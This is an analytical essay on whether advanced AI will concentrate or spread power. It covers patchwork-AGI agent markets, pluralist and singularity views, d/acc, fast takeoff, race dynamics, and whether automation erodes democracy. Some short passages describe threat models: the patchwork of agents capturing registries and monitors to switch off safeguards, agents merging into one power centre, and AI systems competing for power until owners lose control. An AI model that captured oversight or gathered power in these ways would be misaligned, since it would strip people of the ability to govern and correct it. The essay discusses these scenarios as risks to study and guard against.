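In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that agents will be everywhere, and suggest that AGI may first arrive as a "patchwork" of agents that can together do whatever people can, though none of them is generally intelligent. To produce a financial report that none could write alone, one agent might delegate work to a second that finds news and company filings, a third that extracts the figures and a fourth that writes code to analyse the trends. The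 reason to expect such networks is that the best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists, along with software that sends each piece of work to the right one.

A patchwork AGI might be hard to notice. A laboratory can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release date to test it before, and its abilities could jump when someone finds a better way to divide up the work. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore regulate the market in which agents deal with each other as well as the agents themselves. The earlier *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) described such markets as "sandboxes", sealed off from the human economy to varying degrees.

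Every agent in the market would have an identity tied to a legal owner. It would deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and forfeit it for negligent or malicious behaviour. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee for the trouble this caused others. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that surged dangerously, and other rules would keep any one owner or group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

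Somebody has to enforce these rules, and Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the central registries and monitors would become a new target. Whoever captured them, whether people or the patchwork itself, could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons, so power over the agents could still be concentrated even if intelligence were spread across a million of them.

Evans and colleagues would have AI systems check each other. Companies now align their models mainly by having people correct them, which can't keep up with billions of agents. They propose relying instead on institutions with roles that stay the same whoever fills them, like judge and jury in a courtroom. People would fill some of these roles and AI systems would fill others. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI could test whether the executive's risk assessments met constitutional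 standards.

Using AI for such audits may well be better than leaving them to officials with spreadsheets, but checks work only if the checkers fail in different ways. Tomašev and colleagues make this a condition of their layered defences, yet they also expect that agents may be copies of a single base model. If the court and the executive used copies of the same model, both might miss the same faults, and the company that trained it could have biased both. Evans and colleagues call the basic assumption behind the idea of one giant self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong", and worry about policies designed to prevent a technology that may never exist. Evans and his two colleagues belong to a Google research team, so part of the case for a future without a dominant AI comes from one of the industry's most powerful companies.

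Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, is more worried. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he accepted that AI could overtake humans and become the dominant species, but distrusted plans that rely on one group to manage it for everybody. He wanted to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, an approach he called "d/acc", for defensive or decentralised acceleration. It includes air filters and early warning systems for epidemics, software that programmers can mathematically prove to be secure, infrastructure that keeps working when central systems fail, and tools that help people judge information without a censor.

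The programme bears on Bostrom's vulnerable world, in which civilisation has to choose between destruction by a small group and surveillance of everyone. If clean indoor air stops a home-made pathogen from spreading, there is less reason to make everyone wear a camera. But nobody has a defence against every technology that could destroy civilisation, and defences that work against human attackers may not stop a superintelligence.

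In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin, a committed supporter of decentralisation, considered what to do if powerful AI came quickly. He would start with legal liability for the harm it causes. As a stronger measure, he suggested a central control under which industrial AI chips would run only while three international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover every such chip in the world or none, so any of the three bodies could stop them all, but none could exempt its own side. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two to give people time to prepare.

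### Could AI make central rule work?

The pluralist case relies heavily on an old argument against central planning, whose classic version is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered and short-lived. Somebody knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, or that a machine is idle, but a report of this would be out of date by the time it reached the capital. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without anyone collecting it. Siddarth and colleagues make the same point about Soviet planners, who claimed to direct everything but couldn't see enough local detail to do so, and in practice left many decisions to people lower down.

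In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI may turn dictatorships' urge to gather all information in one place from a handicap into a great advantage. Democracies outperformed dictatorships in the twentieth century, he wrote, because they spread out the work of processing information, which no central office could then have done alone. Machine learning makes central processing possible, and works better with more data. A state that ignores privacy and puts a billion people's records in one database should get better algorithms than a state with partial records on a million. If it also made everyone hand over their DNA and medical histories, it could get far ahead in medical research.

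Pluralists concede much of this. Weyl and Tang write that societies whose central actors have very large pools of data and capital have tended to pull ahead in what people see as the AI race. Tomašev and colleagues allow that a centralised system of AI agents may waste less than a centralised human organisation, because the agents can communicate extremely fast and one coordinator could deal with every agent without layers of managers in between.

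Siddarth and colleagues reply that the calculation is too big. By their account, a full statement of preferences over one semester's course schedules at a typical university would take more storage than all the world's computers have. They seem to be counting every conceivable combination of courses. A university with 300 courses has 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But if each student takes five courses, there are only about 20 billion possible schedules, and a laptop can store that list. A planner wouldn't need the list anyway, because it could make useful guesses about what people want from a small sample of their choices, as streaming services already do.

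Even a planner with powerful computers would lack much of the necessary knowledge, because it doesn't exist until people act. A database of what citizens bought last year doesn't show what they will want when somebody invents something new, or what they will think after arguing with their neighbours. A planner who relies on such records has to choose targets that a computer can measure, and may pursue them even when that harms what they were meant to represent. More computing power would only let the planner make this mistake faster. Siddarth and colleagues blame the same mistake for planned cities that no one wanted to live in, and for Facebook's pursuit of engagement, which they say helped to fuel a genocide in Myanmar.

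The people a planner is trying to predict may also have AI. Allen expects generative AI to "accelerate the capacity of everything", including networks of people who support democracy. Firms and citizens with good AI agents could invent new products, tactics and evasions faster, so society would become more complicated as the planner's system improved. This argument fails if the ruler keeps the best AI for itself.

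Both sides can find support in events since 2018. The companies behind the leading language models gained enormously by pooling data, much as Harari's argument implies. But most of that data came from the open internet, which millions of people had written for their own purposes, and American companies built such models before any state with a national surveillance database did.

People lie to officials who can punish them, or keep quiet, so the data rulers collect is unreliable. Surveillance might one day be good enough to overcome this, but AI doesn't give a ruler a reason to use knowledge well. A ruler who knew exactly what everyone wanted could still ignore it, whereas citizens who can remove their government don't have to rely on its goodwill.

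The argument from dispersed knowledge is likely to weaken as AI improves, and it might fail altogether if a system became capable enough. Pluralists would then have to argue that distributing power is good in itself, and defend self-government even where a central AI would run things better.

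## How the two pictures differ

The table sets the usual singularity-centred picture beside the usual pluralist one, though few people hold every view in either column.

| | Singularity-centred picture | Pluralist picture |
|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | An ability that one system can have, and can increase by improving itself | Something that people, institutions and machines do together, in many forms |
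| Centres of power | Probably one in the end | Many, with overlapping membership |
| What makes the outcome safe | The dominant system, or whoever controls it, has good aims | Different holders of power can check and correct each other |
| What citizens do | Influence their governments beforehand, then live under the winner's rules | Go on making decisions together, in elections and in smaller groups |
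| Failure feared most | A misaligned superintelligence, or a dictatorship that never ends | A few companies or governments that nobody can hold to account |
| What to build now | Safe AI, or a way to delay it until it is safe | Tools that add to people's abilities and help them cooperate |

Tang says the two futures differ for citizens in whose relationships still matter. Under Plurality, people can do and understand things they couldn't before and make decisions together quickly. In a singularity, only the connections between a few individuals remain important.

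Pluralists' advice on whether to build a technology depends on whether it adds a human ability or replaces one. In her interview with Gultasli, Allen gives the example of Zoom, which gave people the new ability to see across thousands of miles without taking over anything they already did. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion needn't object to Zoom, but would point out that better video calls won't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Siddarth and colleagues see some value in AI safety work, but think it can leave people on the defensive, trying to contain a force that an unscrupulous developer may release anyway.

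### A prediction, a value and a strategy

The two pictures differ on a prediction, a value and a strategy: whether AI capability will concentrate in one place; whether spreading power is good in itself, even when it makes government slower or worse; and what people should do now.

Answering one of these three questions doesn't settle the other two. For instance, even if capability is going to gather in one place, it doesn't follow that democracies should try to get there first. Amodei and Tegmark both expect extremely powerful AI and don't want a dictator to have it, but they disagree about whether democracies should race to build it.

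Bostrom combines answers from both columns of the table. He expects a singleton, but he thinks a good one could protect two things pluralists care about, equality and variety. One of his reasons for favouring a good singleton is that it could prevent extreme inequality. He also suggests that it might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, so that one society's mistakes would not affect everyone. A pluralist might answer that the singleton could later stop permitting this variety.

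### One centre or many, accountable or not

Power can have one centre or many. In either case, citizens may or may not be able to remove the people in charge and change what they do, so there are four possibilities.

| | Accountable to citizens | Not accountable to citizens |
|---|---|---|
| **One centre** | Bostrom's democratic world republic | A dictatorship backed by AI |
| **Many centres** | The Plurality ideal | Competing companies or AI systems that no public controls |

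A centre of power is anything that can make a decision and enforce it, so we can't tell how many centres there are by counting machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how large numbers of AI agents might coordinate so closely that they formed one entity, able to carry out strategies beyond any of its members. That entity would be a single centre of power even if it contained a million agents.

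In a world republic, democracy would depend on one set of institutions. Suppose any democracy has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to someone who abolishes elections. A world republic would then have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If thirty separate democracies ran the same risk independently, about eleven would survive the century, and they could help the others recover. Real democracies often fail in waves, so having many countries protects democracy less than this calculation suggests.

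A dictatorship can be a single centre for the people who live in it without covering the world. AI could help a dictator watch them, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* points out that repression leaves the dictator's models with little open dissent to learn from. In Mao's China, officials exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved. Mao still stayed in power until he died, so a dictatorship can last even when it is badly informed.

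The Plurality ideal is demanding because every centre has to answer to somebody, including companies and associations as well as the state. Allen thinks older institutions came closer to this than newer ones do. Newspapers and universities depended on freedom of expression as they developed, and they defended it. Digital platforms don't necessarily need that freedom to grow, and American law largely exempts them from liability for what their users post, whereas a newspaper can be sued for libel over what it prints.

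Adding more platforms doesn't give users democratic control over them. Donald Trump's Truth Social gave Americans another network to choose from, but its users can't vote on how it is run. Customers can at least put some pressure on a company by leaving it. But when an employer rejects a job applicant based on software's output, the applicant can't pressure the software company this way, because they aren't its customer.

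OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how powerful organisations can restrain each other without giving the public any say. The board dismissed Altman, its chief executive, over concerns about his candour. As O'Sullivan recounts in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. He soon returned as chief executive. The board, the staff and Microsoft all exercised power, though the public had elected none of them. If AI systems competed for power in this way, even their owners might gradually lose track of the decisions, a danger known as gradual disempowerment.

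A single centre therefore need not be undemocratic, and many centres need not be democratic.

### Whether pluralists assume away a fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or less. Critics of pluralism can argue that its plans work only if this never happens.

The charge is fair against some pluralists. Siddarth and colleagues chose not to direct their argument at AGI, partly because many of them thought the idea too poorly defined to be worth opposing. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which shares many of their views, traces the debate to 1990s science fiction and says the real singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. But a story isn't false because it is old, and Good had already described the mechanism in 1965.

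The essay's better argument is about bureaucracy. Officials constantly have to choose between goals with no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, an American agency had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the wider economy. Optimising software can't settle such a choice, because someone must first decide how much each goal matters. This is a good reason to doubt that AI can replace a civil service, but a much weaker reason to doubt a fast takeoff. For that, AI would need to excel at research, hacking and weapons design, where it is often clear whether something works.

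*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how such an explosion could threaten pluralist institutions. An explosion could give one state a decisive military lead, and it could let people with secret access to the best AI systems use them to persuade key officials. Threats might also grow faster than protection against them, because protection often depends more on physical work, which AI can't speed up as much.

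Allen's main remedy for concentrated power is breaking up monopolies. The American government's case against Standard Oil took four and a half years, from the filing of the suit in November 1906 to the Supreme Court's break-up order in May 1911. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a case that long would end years too late.

Evans and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion may happen, and expect it to be social, as they think earlier leaps such as language and writing were. But those leaps took centuries or longer, so they are weak evidence of how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Social leaps can also concentrate power, as writing did when it helped emperors rule distant provinces.

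AI might also speed up the response by helping with safety research and adaptation to new risks. It couldn't shorten elections or trials nearly as much, since voters and jurors need time to hear the arguments. A pluralist who takes a fast takeoff seriously would therefore want laws on inspection rights, ownership limits and emergency powers in place before it started.

### Whether talk of a singularity brings about concentration

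The opposite charge is that predicting concentrated power helps to cause it. O'Sullivan argues that the prophecy fulfils itself by drawing money and researchers towards AGI and away from other kinds of AI. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that talk of AGI makes its arrival look inevitable, which gives governments an excuse not to act.

A belief in decisive advantage can also change what it is sensible to do. Suppose a company thinks that launching its system today carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that another year of safety work would cut this to 10 per cent. There is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will launch during that year, at the same 20 per cent risk, and the first launch determines whether there is a catastrophe. If the company would lose only some business by coming second, waiting reduces the overall risk to 15 per cent, so it should wait. If it believes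 that coming second is itself a catastrophe, waiting carries a 55 per cent risk, and launching today looks safer.

OpenAI's early history is the best evidence that this kind of thinking affects real decisions. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation drawn largely from Musk's lawsuit. In a later email in the same compilation, their co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, but they also feared that Musk himself might. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their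 2017 warning that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

OpenAI was founded partly out of fear that one company would control advanced AI. Its creation made the industry less concentrated than if Google had been alone, but it also gave rivals another competitor to worry about. OpenAI says that by early 2017 it had realised it would need billions of dollars for computing power, which meant concentrating a great deal of money in one organisation.

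The effect on governments is harder to judge. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how belief in a fast takeoff and a decisive advantage spread among President Biden's officials, who concentrated on denying China advanced chips. Yet China's main AI strategy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* nevertheless says that Washington and Beijing both know AGI is unsafe, but are more afraid that the other will get it first.

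Later events suggest that the race doesn't depend on talk of a singularity. Several of President Trump's officials rejected the idea that AGI was close, and his adviser Sriram Krishnan called it "a distraction". The administration still sought "global dominance" in AI by getting the world to use American technology. Companies had commercial reasons to encourage this. Mark Zuckerberg had already warned senators in 2018 that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead.

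The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also links AGI talk to the concentration of power inside government. It says such speculation helped inspire DOGE, Musk's project to cut the federal bureaucracy, though it allows for many other causes. Before the cuts, someone close to DOGE told one of the essay's writers that dismissing experts wouldn't harm national security, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This remark from one unnamed person doesn't show how the people in charge made their decisions.

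Believing in superintelligence doesn't commit anyone to racing, either. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that racing isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Fear of dangerous AI has also led governments to impose checks. Biden's executive order required the most powerful developers to share technical information with an elected government. O'Sullivan complains that these obligations, the order's most forceful, targeted the largest models instead of present harms. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

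Singularity talk has probably added to concentration, but large computing costs, profit and national rivalry would have encouraged concentration anyway. A prediction with bad effects may also still be right. If a fast takeoff is coming, keeping quiet about it would leave voters unprepared.

### Who keeps power spread

Power doesn't stay spread out by itself, because companies buy their rivals and states conquer their neighbours. Allen's trust-busting requires a government stronger than the companies it breaks up. Siddarth and colleagues want many approaches to flourish within a human rights framework, but somebody has to enforce those rights when a group abuses its own members.

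A government can enforce the law without being stronger than everyone else combined. Suppose it has 30 per cent of the power in a country and five companies have 14 per cent each. It can defeat any one of them, but not all five together, so they can resist it if it becomes a tyranny. The danger is that they could also unite against it when it is enforcing the law.

Another way to restrain the enforcer is to divide it. Evans and colleagues borrow the American founders' principle that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly proposes institutions that let four kinds of actor constrain each other's power. Some technology also reduces the need for enforcement. Bostrom noted that cryptography could make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong central control.

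Rejecting a world authority doesn't necessarily leave people freer, because their own governments might watch them just as closely as it would. According to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the investor Peter Thiel believes warnings of existential risk from AGI pave the way for global tyranny, and would counter it with military competition and states that use AI for surveillance.

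If a small lead can become decisive, mutual checks may not be enough. An enforcer would have to find every project that could start an intelligence explosion, including those run by the strongest states, and stop it in time. An agency that could do this would be almost a singleton. Buterin tries to avoid this by proposing weekly permits for AI chips, with control divided among three bodies. But the states that host the chips would have to accept the controls before any of them believed it was about to win.

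## The argument that democracy declines when people lose their leverage

Democracy might decline if rulers stopped needing ordinary people, even without a superintelligence, an arms race or a coup. Rulers have long needed people to work, fight and obey, and they lose a great deal when people refuse, which gives people leverage. If machines did the working, fighting and policing, citizens could still have votes, but they would have little leverage if somebody took those votes away.

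### Two centuries of democracy in five thousand years of states

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel set out the argument in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). The first states appeared about five thousand years ago, and nearly all states were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Some small Greek states were close to democratic for a couple of hundred years, but this didn't last. Garfinkel thought nobody sensible a thousand years ago would have predicted the recent surge in democracy.

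Trends that last two centuries sometimes reverse. Witch-hunting took off in Europe at the start of the sixteenth century, killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and had nearly disappeared by the early eighteenth. Christianity, on the other hand, has lasted almost two thousand years. Garfinkel gave roughly a four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years than today, assuming that people and states still exist then.

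That number is hard to defend from history alone. Nobody has counted how many two-century trends continued and how many reversed, and it isn't clear whether democracy is more like Christianity, which lasted, or witch-hunting, which largely died out. To forecast democracy's future, we need some idea of why it spread when it did and whether that cause will last.

Garfinkel's main candidate for what made democracy spread is industrialisation. In a farming economy the elite's wealth is mostly land, which poor people want and a government can easily divide among them. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial employers also gain from some of what voters ask for, such as schools, so democracy threatens them less than it threatened landowners. Refusing democracy is also riskier in an industrial economy, because workers in cities can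 organise, mass armies arm commoners, and a stoppage in one part of a long supply chain can halt the rest.

Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, machines could suppress protests, and educating people would no longer make anyone else richer. If a large class lived on welfare payments while a few people owned the machines, voters would probably demand more redistribution, and elites would get nothing in return for it. Garfinkel compared the present, between industrialisation and automation, to a valley where democracy happens to grow well. He said he had little confidence in any theory of democracy, but he would still bet on decline.

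### Why elites ever share power

Much of this argument is based on the theory in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. They divide society into a small rich elite and a large group of poorer citizens, and ask why the elite would ever let the citizens vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson's (2006) answer depends on two kinds of power, which they describe in *Our Argument*, the book's second chapter. Power is "de jure" when political institutions allocate it, as when a party wins a British election. A group has "de facto" power if it can get its way by force. Citizens in a dictatorship sometimes have a lot of de facto power, but seldom for long, because crowds go home and armies demobilise. If the elite promises higher taxes on the rich to calm a rebellious crowd, the crowd has good reason to expect the elite to cancel them next year. The promise becomes believable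 if citizens use their temporary power to gain the right to vote, because they then have a lasting say in policy.

In the simplest version of the model, θ is the share of national income that goes to the rich, and μ is the share that a revolt would destroy. The model assumes that a revolt succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing. Citizens would then divide 1 − μ of today's income among themselves, instead of the 1 − θ they divide now. Citizens therefore gain from a revolt only if θ is greater than μ. If the rich take half of all income, citizens gain from a revolt that destroys 40 per cent of it, but not from one that destroys 60 per cent.

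The elite can also use force, which costs it a share κ of its income. Democracy costs it income too, because voters tax all incomes at one rate and divide the proceeds equally. Suppose the elite is a fraction δ of the population and receives a share θ of national income, the tax rate is τ, and taxation wastes a share C of national income. Democracy then costs the elite a fraction [τ(θ − δ) + δC] / θ of its income. When the alternative is democracy, the elite represses if κ is smaller than this fraction. The fraction rises with θ, so greater inequality gives the elite a stronger motive to repress.

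This argument implies that democracy arises only at middling levels of inequality. In a fairly equal dictatorship, citizens would gain too little from a revolt to threaten one, which is how Acemoglu and Robinson explain the weak pressure for change in Singapore. In a very unequal dictatorship, such as apartheid South Africa, the elite would prefer repression to democracy. They cite two studies from 2004 that tentatively support this pattern.

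### A worked example

In a made-up example, a country of 100 people earns 100 coins a year, and its 10 richest people rule it. Automation raises their income from 50 coins to 80 while total income stays the same, and automated policing becomes good enough to defeat every revolt.

| Coins a year | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the rich | 50 | 80 |
| Income of the citizens | 50 | 20 |
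| Citizens' income after a revolt | 55 | 0 |
| Citizens' income in a democracy | 57.5 | 39 |
| Cost of democracy to the rich | 12.5 | 29 |
| Cost of repression to the rich | 20 | 4 |

Before automation, a revolt would destroy 45 coins and leave the citizens with 55, so they would gain from it. Voters in a democracy would choose a 30 per cent tax, which raises 30 coins and wastes 5. The citizens would pay 15 and get back 22.5, leaving them with 57.5, which is more than they would have after a revolt. The rich could offer the same tax without holding elections. But if the citizens think there is only an even chance that the rich will keep this promise, they can expect 53.75 on average, and would rather revolt. Since repression would cost the rich 20 coins and democracy only 12.5, they give everyone the vote.

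After automation, voters would want a 40 per cent tax that raises 40 coins and wastes 10. This tax would cost the rich 29 coins, while automated policing costs them 4, so they keep power and share nothing.

Greater inequality on its own would have made the citizens more dangerous to the elite. If revolt still destroyed only 45 coins, it would nearly triple the citizens' income, and even democracy would not be enough to stop them from revolting. The elite can safely ignore them only because of the policing. In the book's fuller version of the model, revolt would destroy everything in quiet times, so the elite has to worry only in a crisis such as a war or a slump. Automated policing would in effect make revolt as futile in a crisis as it is in quiet times.

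That example begins in a dictatorship, but people in rich democracies already have the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think that coups follow the same logic in reverse. When an elite has a chance to seize power, voters can promise it lower taxes, but the elite has no reason to believe they will keep that promise once the danger has passed. Inequality makes a coup more tempting because democracy then costs the elite more. If automation increases inequality, it could therefore strengthen the elite's motive for a coup, although the elite would also need the means to carry one out.

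The model also leaves out much of what people care about in politics. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that people judge a form of government mainly by what it does for them, and quote the Chartist J. R. Stephens, who in 1839 called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question". They admit that this explains votes for men better than votes for women. Women got the vote later than men in almost every European country, and few elites can have feared that women would overthrow them if denied it. So at least one major extension of democracy owed much to something other than the threat of revolt.

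### Drift, taxes, skills and war

In Garfinkel's account, elites stop sharing power because they no longer benefit from it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control without anyone deciding to take it from them. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans to run them. Companies and governments that replace people with cheaper and better AI will tend to outcompete those that don't, and as people lose influence over one of these systems, they lose more influence over the others. For example, a company with few employees can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that suit AI, and a government that depends on that company's taxes has less reason to listen to anyone else. Eventually even the owners and officials might not be in control.

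This version is harder to guard against because there is no would-be dictator to remove. But it can happen only if society fails many times to correct course. Mass unemployment is easy to notice, and voters could object to it while their votes still counted.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses more on money and compares AI to oil. A government funded by taxes on its people has a selfish reason to educate them and keep them healthy, which a government funded by oil lacks. If AI produced most of the income, companies and states would have little reason to invest in people, and schools and hospitals could deteriorate long before anyone interfered with elections. Drago and Laine want to prevent AI catastrophes without centralising control, spread AI that adds to people's abilities, and make institutions more democratic.

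Taxes on employment supply just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States and 46 per cent in Britain, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* If AI took most jobs, this revenue would collapse just as the unemployed needed support. A government could tax AI companies instead, but it would depend heavily on their success and might put their interests ahead of the public's.

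Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful about rich countries. He distinguishes full automation from "quasi-automation", which he considers more likely and in which firms still need very skilled workers. Those workers would keep their leverage, though they might not use it to help anyone else. He also thinks elections can repair some of the damage, because politicians who fear losing office will respond to angry voters, for example by paying for retraining or blocking some of the technology. This works only if the shock isn't too sudden and the politicians aren't beholden to particular interests. In 2012, the richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 40 per cent of federal campaign contributions, compared with 10 to 15 per cent until the early 1990s.

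Boix expects AI to harm democracy more in poorer countries than in richer ones. Poorer countries have attracted factories by offering cheap labour, but a fully automated factory can be anywhere, so its owner may choose to put it near customers in Europe or America. A poor country could then lose the growth and the middle class that help to sustain democracy, and it would have less money to compensate the people who lose out.

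His evidence about wealth is striking but getting old. Of 69 democracies that broke down between 1800 and 2007, none had an income per head above $10,000. V-Dem has since classed Hungary and Turkey, both richer than that, as electoral autocracies. A rich democracy can evidently decline, and these two did so without mass automation.

Boix also differs from the simple model on how growth affects democracy. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a billionaire minds losing a third of his income as much as a shopkeeper does, so the elite's choice stays the same if every income and cost grows tenfold. Boix assumes that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, which would make democracy easier for a very rich elite to tolerate. He is surely right about money, but elites may also want power for its own sake, and there is little reason to think that people tire of power as they gain more.

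The reasons a country becomes a democracy can differ from the reasons it remains one, and in *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) looks at how AI would affect both. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason democracy arose, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is a weak objection to Acemoglu and Robinson, because their account also includes the threat of strikes, riots and demonstrations, which don't require guns. He puts more weight on war. Governments needed huge armies and the taxes to pay for them, and gave people votes in return. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars.

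He argues that democracies then lasted partly because they outperformed dictatorships. He cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 per cent, and research showing that democracies have usually won their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully. He thinks AI could erase these advantages. Autonomous weapons don't need motivated soldiers, automated laboratories might be just as inventive under a dictator, and central rule might start to work better, as Harari argued. Democracy could therefore lose ground through competition between states, even if citizens still had some leverage over their own governments.

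Weapons could also help citizens. Von Knebel notes that autonomous drones may spread to groups outside government, which would give rulers a reason to keep the public content. But terrorists could use the drones too, so their spread shouldn't be counted as good news for democracy.

### What oil did to democracy

Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing test of what happens when rulers don't need their people's work. An oil field takes few workers to run, and the money goes to whoever controls the field.

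In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to compare each state's reliance on oil exports with its democracy score five years later, allowing for income, religion and several other factors. Greater reliance on oil exports went with less democracy. For a state as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, the estimated effect was a reduction of about one and a half points on a ten-point scale. Ross found some support for each of three explanations: oil governments can tax lightly and buy support, they can spend more on security forces, and their people don't move into the kinds of education and jobs that lead to demands for democracy.

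Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing oil states with other states can mislead, because Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. So they followed 168 countries over time, using data that went back as far as 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew. On the whole, the countries did not, and many of the estimates linked higher resource income to more democracy.

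In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profits. During that decade, many governments nationalised their oil industries and began collecting the profits themselves.

If they are right, the important question about AI is who receives the profits. Most governments today own no leading AI company, so they resemble the oil states of the 1950s more than those of the 1980s. They could lose tax revenue without gaining a windfall that would let them ignore their citizens. The United States and China are different because they could tax or take over the AI companies on their territory.

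It also matters whether owners can move their AI abroad. Boix expects digital know-how to be hard for governments to tax, which in his theory makes owners less afraid of democracy. The chips, power stations and data centres that run AI are much easier to find, and in that respect AI is more like an oil field.

Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. That fits a milder version of the resource curse, in which oil money helps existing dictators survive but doesn't turn well-run democracies into dictatorships. But no oil state has been able to do without its people entirely. Norway still needs nurses and teachers, for example, and Saudi Arabia needs soldiers. The evidence from oil states therefore covers only a partial loss of leverage, and a complete loss could be much worse.

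### Facial recognition and protest in China

The worked example assumes that repression is cheap and effective. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and two other economists tested whether facial recognition already makes it so in China. They combined nearly three million government contracts with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in the 2010s and 2020. After unrest in an area, its local government bought more facial-recognition AI for its police.

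Governments buy the technology where they expect unrest, which makes it hard to tell whether it then reduces protest. The study therefore used the weather, which affects protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. People are more likely to protest on dry, pleasant days than in heavy rain. In areas that had bought more of the technology, good weather led to less additional unrest than it did elsewhere. Repression also helped the companies that won the contracts, which went on to develop more new software, including for ordinary customers.

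This is the best direct evidence that AI can weaken a form of leverage, but it concerns local protests in a country that was already a dictatorship. News reports may also miss protests, especially if areas that buy more surveillance have stricter censors.

In November 2022 people in cities across China protested against Covid lockdowns, despite one of the world's largest surveillance camera networks. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests weren't the only reason, since the lockdowns were also damaging the economy, but the cameras evidently hadn't made large protests impossible. The dictator in the worked example has far better machines than China had in 2022.

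Boix expects AI to favour whoever is already in power, but to do less harm where courts and civil society are strong enough to stop abuses. AI could in principle help protesters organise, but he reviewed research on earlier digital technology and found little evidence that it had helped opposition movements bring democracy to authoritarian countries.

### Whether votes outlast the leverage behind them

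Pensioners are the obvious counterexample to the leverage argument. They can't go on strike and no army would conscript them, but they are among the best-protected voters in rich democracies. In France, voting worked after strikes had failed. In 2023 unions stopped trains and refineries, and more than a million people marched in a single day, but the government still raised the pension age from 62 to 64. It suspended the increase in late 2025, after an election had cost it seats and it needed opposition votes in parliament to survive.

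But pensioners have allies with leverage. Workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. If someone abolished elections, train drivers, civil servants and soldiers might resist on pensioners' behalf. In a fully automated economy, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with no workers left to help. So pensioners show only that one group can keep its political power without working while others still work.

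Democracies have also survived the loss of particular kinds of leverage. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Union membership in America has fallen from about a third of workers after the Second World War to around a tenth. Neither country took the vote away from the people who lost this leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory should lead us to expect this, since the vote was meant to outlast the crisis in which citizens won it. Constitutions and habits also help it last, and a rich person who grew up in a democracy may never consider whether abolishing it would benefit them.

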